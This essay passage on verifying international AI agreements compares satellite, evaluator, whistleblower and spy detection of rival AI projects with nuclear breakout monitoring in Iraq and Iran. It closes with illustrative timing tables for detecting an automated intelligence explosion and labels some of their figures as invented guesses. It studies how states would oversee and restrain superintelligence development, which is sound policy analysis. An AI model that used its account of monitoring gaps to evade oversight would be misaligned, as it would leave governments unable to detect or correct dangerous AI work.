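The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what an agreement could achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the group's proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI, in which the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, it says that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began deep into an intelligence explosion.

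### Models, reports and resident evaluators

Most outsiders get their first direct evidence of what a company's AI can do when the company releases a model. By then the company may have been using the model in its own research for months, and governments then add further delays. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release. Remler wants such assessments within 72 hours.

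A release can also understate a company's capabilities, because the company may have kept a better model for itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests testing models for gains that a company's declared work cannot explain, which could point to hidden research. Inspectors would need the improved model to run this test, and a company hiding research would have a reason to withhold it.

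Company reports could arrive sooner if the law set a timetable. The Decoder describes Anthropic's proposal that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and notify the government of serious security incidents within 15 days. If a project is equally likely to cross a threshold on any day, readers of a six-monthly report would learn of it three months later on average, plus the time needed to write the report. The company also chooses the wording, and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate in August 2026 but left readers with the wrong impression.

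Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for independent evaluators with sufficient access to frontier models. Evaluators who worked inside a company all year could report within days or weeks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for high-risk AI organisations. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the nearest precedent in AI, although Anthropic decided what METR could publish. A foreign government would also have to trust evaluators it hadn't chosen.

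### Whistleblowers, inspectors and spies

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, including what managers intend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that they could also expose a project that its owner had split among many small clusters. But they tend to be slow. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organisation. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample includes only people who exposed something, so many secrets probably last longer.

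Automation would make warnings from insiders less likely, because a project that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might talk. Scher expects AI systems to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, though people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI.

Inspectors can examine a project directly if governments are willing to send them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. At a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to look for hidden rooms full of chips. Finding out what the visible chips are doing takes more preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify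 rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which might include building and installing special hardware. Governments that reached an agreement in a crisis would have to start without that hardware.

Espionage needs no agreement. A good source inside a laboratory might report within days that a project has crossed a threshold, but a state may need years to recruit one. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding intelligence services with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important.

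Some of the most important work leaves almost nothing for technical spying to find. Scher cites an analysis showing that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing whether an idea works at large scale takes many more chips, so outsiders are more likely to notice that stage.

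### Four obstacles to watching a rival

These gaps matter especially for MAIM, because states that threaten each other's projects have to know when to act. Arnold, a political scientist, sets out four problems:

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress.
2. Progress may be too fast for anyone to follow.
3. The work may be spread over many laboratories and sites.
4. Spying on a rival's project can itself lead to escalation.

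DeepSeek's R1 is Arnold's main example of the first problem. Arnold suggests also watching algorithms, skilled workers and energy. This would probably reduce surprises, but it would also produce more ambiguous signs, and a government would need a way to decide which of them justified an attack.

Arnold discusses Nick Bostrom's scenario in which AI passes from human level to superintelligence in "minutes, hours, or days". No government could respond that quickly. This is an extreme case, since training a new model still takes weeks or months, but a slower rise could be nearly as dangerous. A state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can wait for better evidence or attack at once. The rival knows this and may attack first. Uncertainty about speed can therefore cause a war even if neither side is near superintelligence.

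Decentralisation looks like the weakest of Arnold's objections for now. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and more in Europe, but few organisations can afford the largest training runs. The problem will grow if developers learn to train well across scattered sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI-assisted verification could help by then, but Arnold replies that those tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

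Arnold thinks China can observe American companies more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's government has close ties with its leading firms. However, Chinese companies publish more of their models than American companies do. If the American government sees less, it might be more likely to act on its worst assumptions.

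The fourth problem makes the others worse. When states can't judge a rival's progress from its hardware, they have to spy more closely, and a stolen file that shows how far the rival has got may also help the thief catch up. The target can't easily tell whether the spies wanted to measure its progress or copy its work. It might respond with tighter secrecy, or with false information that makes its project look less advanced. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some spying on each other during the Cold War, but Arnold doubts that states can count on the same tolerance when both sides think the winner will gain global dominance.

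### Why inspectors could calculate nuclear breakout

Nuclear inspectors have had a much better measure. *Breakout time* is the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. For a uranium bomb, the state has to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units*. Starting from natural uranium, one bomb takes about 5,000 units:

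$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{\text{separative work needed for one bomb}}{\text{centrifuges} \times \text{work per centrifuge per year}}$$

The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with about 5,000 centrifuges in use, all of Iran's oldest type. Each did roughly one unit of enrichment work a year, so breakout would have taken about a year. A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens that time because some of the work is already done. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%.

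The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could supply the inputs because its inspectors counted centrifuges, weighed uranium, and used cameras and seals to check that nobody moved either. Physics fixes the amount of enrichment work needed, so the answer did not change with each new research paper. The calculation assumes there are no secret plants and leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a usable weapon.

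An AI version would divide the number of operations needed to build superintelligence by the number a cluster can perform each year. Running at half their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in 23 days, 10²⁷ in about eight months and 10²⁸ in more than six years. Inspectors could measure the cluster, but nobody knows which of those totals, if any, would be enough, and better algorithms keep reducing the number required.

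| What helps nuclear inspectors | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges and reactors they can count | Chips and data centres |
| Few suppliers of essential equipment | Even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| A fixed amount of work for each bomb | None |
| Material they can weigh and seal | None, because anyone with access can copy model weights without removing the original |
| A level of enrichment far above what most civilian reactors need | Only a weak one, because ordinary products and AI research can use the same model |

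### What happened in Iraq and Iran

Good measurements have not always led to good decisions. Israel timed its June 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor to come before Iraq loaded the fuel, because an attack on a working reactor might have spread radioactive material. The approaching start-up was easy to see, since France had supplied the reactor and the IAEA was inspecting it, but governments disagreed about what Iraq meant to do with it. After the attack, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme and turned to secret uranium enrichment. Foreign governments learned the full scale only when inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a visible data centre could likewise push an AI project into smaller sites that outsiders can't find.

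In 2003 the United States and its allies made the opposite error, invading Iraq over weapons they believed it was hiding. American intelligence agencies had interpreted ambiguous evidence, including a purchase of aluminium tubes, as signs of a revived nuclear programme. Better access had begun to correct the mistake, and shortly before the invasion the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of such a programme. The governments that wanted to act did not wait for further inspections. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

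Iran is the best test of a precise red line. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew one on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. Iran was not to accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium to make a bomb after further enrichment, an amount usually put at about 240 kilograms. Inspectors could measure the stockpile, and Iran stayed below the limit by converting part of it into a form used for reactor fuel. But it also installed more centrifuges, which the line did not cover, and so shortened the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

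The 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time again. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. By 2022 its stock was enough for one bomb if enriched further, and by June 2025 it was enough for about ten. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined nine days later. Inspectors had reported the growing stock for years, so a failure to detect it did not delay the response. Iran's intent remained uncertain, and in March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

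The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also ended much of the monitoring that had let outsiders calculate Iran's breakout time. The IAEA's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, dates from the day Israel attacked. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* recounts. In September 2026 the agency said it could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

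By November, the gap in the IAEA's knowledge had lasted almost 18 months. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors enter. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran's stated reasons for restricting access included an American reward for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Paying informants may therefore reduce inspectors' access.

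### Can threats win inspections?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that threats of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis called this circular because a state needs the inspections before it can tell whether a rival's project has become an intolerable threat.

Abecassis considers whether a state could instead threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, or with no connection to AI at all. The state would then not need to know exactly which project had crossed the threshold. But states have good reason to resist such blackmail, and Abecassis thinks that any transparency obtained through coercion would need the closest scrutiny.

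Another way to break the circle is to tie the threat to a refusal of inspections, which everyone can see. Iraq offers some support for this, since it readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. But it was invaded anyway, which gives other governments reason to doubt that opening their sites will protect them. Iran has since gone further, saying it would not hold talks on monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*).

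Both countries were also much weaker than the states threatening them, whereas the United States and China could each retaliate. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which offered sanctions relief in return for inspections and limits on the nuclear program, is a more promising model for the United States and China than a threat alone, though it lasted only three years before the United States withdrew.

### A large cluster under construction

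Suppose that a rival state treats the construction of a very large AI cluster as a trigger. The builders need 18 months from breaking ground to finish it and another four to train a dangerous model, after which action would no longer work. The remaining figures are also invented. Analysts take six months to recognise what the site is, since early groundworks could be for anything. They spend four more on chip records and human sources, their government takes three to decide, and an embargo on the remaining chips takes two to have an effect:

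$$6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 \text{ months} < 22 \text{ months}$$

The government has seven months to spare, enough to ask for an inspection or try diplomacy first. But the inequality can fail for a faster project. xAI said it built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days by using an existing factory. If construction takes four months and training takes another four, the limit falls to eight months, and the same response would come seven months late. To act in time, the government would have to track chip orders before the chips reached the building and agree on its response in advance.

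A cluster is only weak evidence of danger, so any months to spare are most useful for finding out more.

### Automated research inside a closed company

Now suppose that a company hands its research over to AI in a data centre that already exists. Nothing changes outside the building. Assume that action stops working halfway between the crossing and superintelligence. The time each actor needs, in weeks, might be:

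| Actor | Detect | Verify | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 2 | 2 | 1 | Under 1 day | 5 |
| Its government, with resident evaluators | 2 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| A rival state without access | 26 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 50 |

The eleven-week figure matches the length of METR's investigation at Anthropic, and the other figures are guesses. The rival's figure is 26 weeks on the assumption that it learns of the change only when the company releases an unexpectedly capable model. The next table shows how many weeks each actor would have left. A negative number means the actor would be too late.

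| From crossing to superintelligence | Weeks in which action works | Company | Its government | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3 | −2 | −15 | −47 |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 1.5 | −11.5 | −43.5 |
| 6 months | 13 | 8 | −5 | −37 |
| 1 year | 26 | 21 | 8 | −24 |
| 2 years | 52 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| 5 years | 130 | 125 | 112 | 80 |

To be able to act, the company needs the whole process to take at least 10 weeks, its government at least 36, and the rival at least 100. Hendrycks has said that a recursion "would likely take months", which might leave enough time for the company or its government but not for a rival without access. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could take "a year or two", and the rival would have enough time only if it took nearly the full two years.

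The assumption that action would work until the halfway point is also a guess. If it stopped working a quarter of the way through, the process would have to last almost four years for the rival to succeed. The rival could improve its chances most by learning of the crossing sooner. A well-placed source who reported it after four weeks would save 22 weeks, while preparing the sabotage in advance would cut that step from eight weeks to one, saving only seven. With the source, and with action possible until halfway, the rival could succeed if the process took a little over a year. But the decision to attack would then depend heavily on one person's report from inside a foreign company, and the rival would have only 12 weeks to check whether the report was true.
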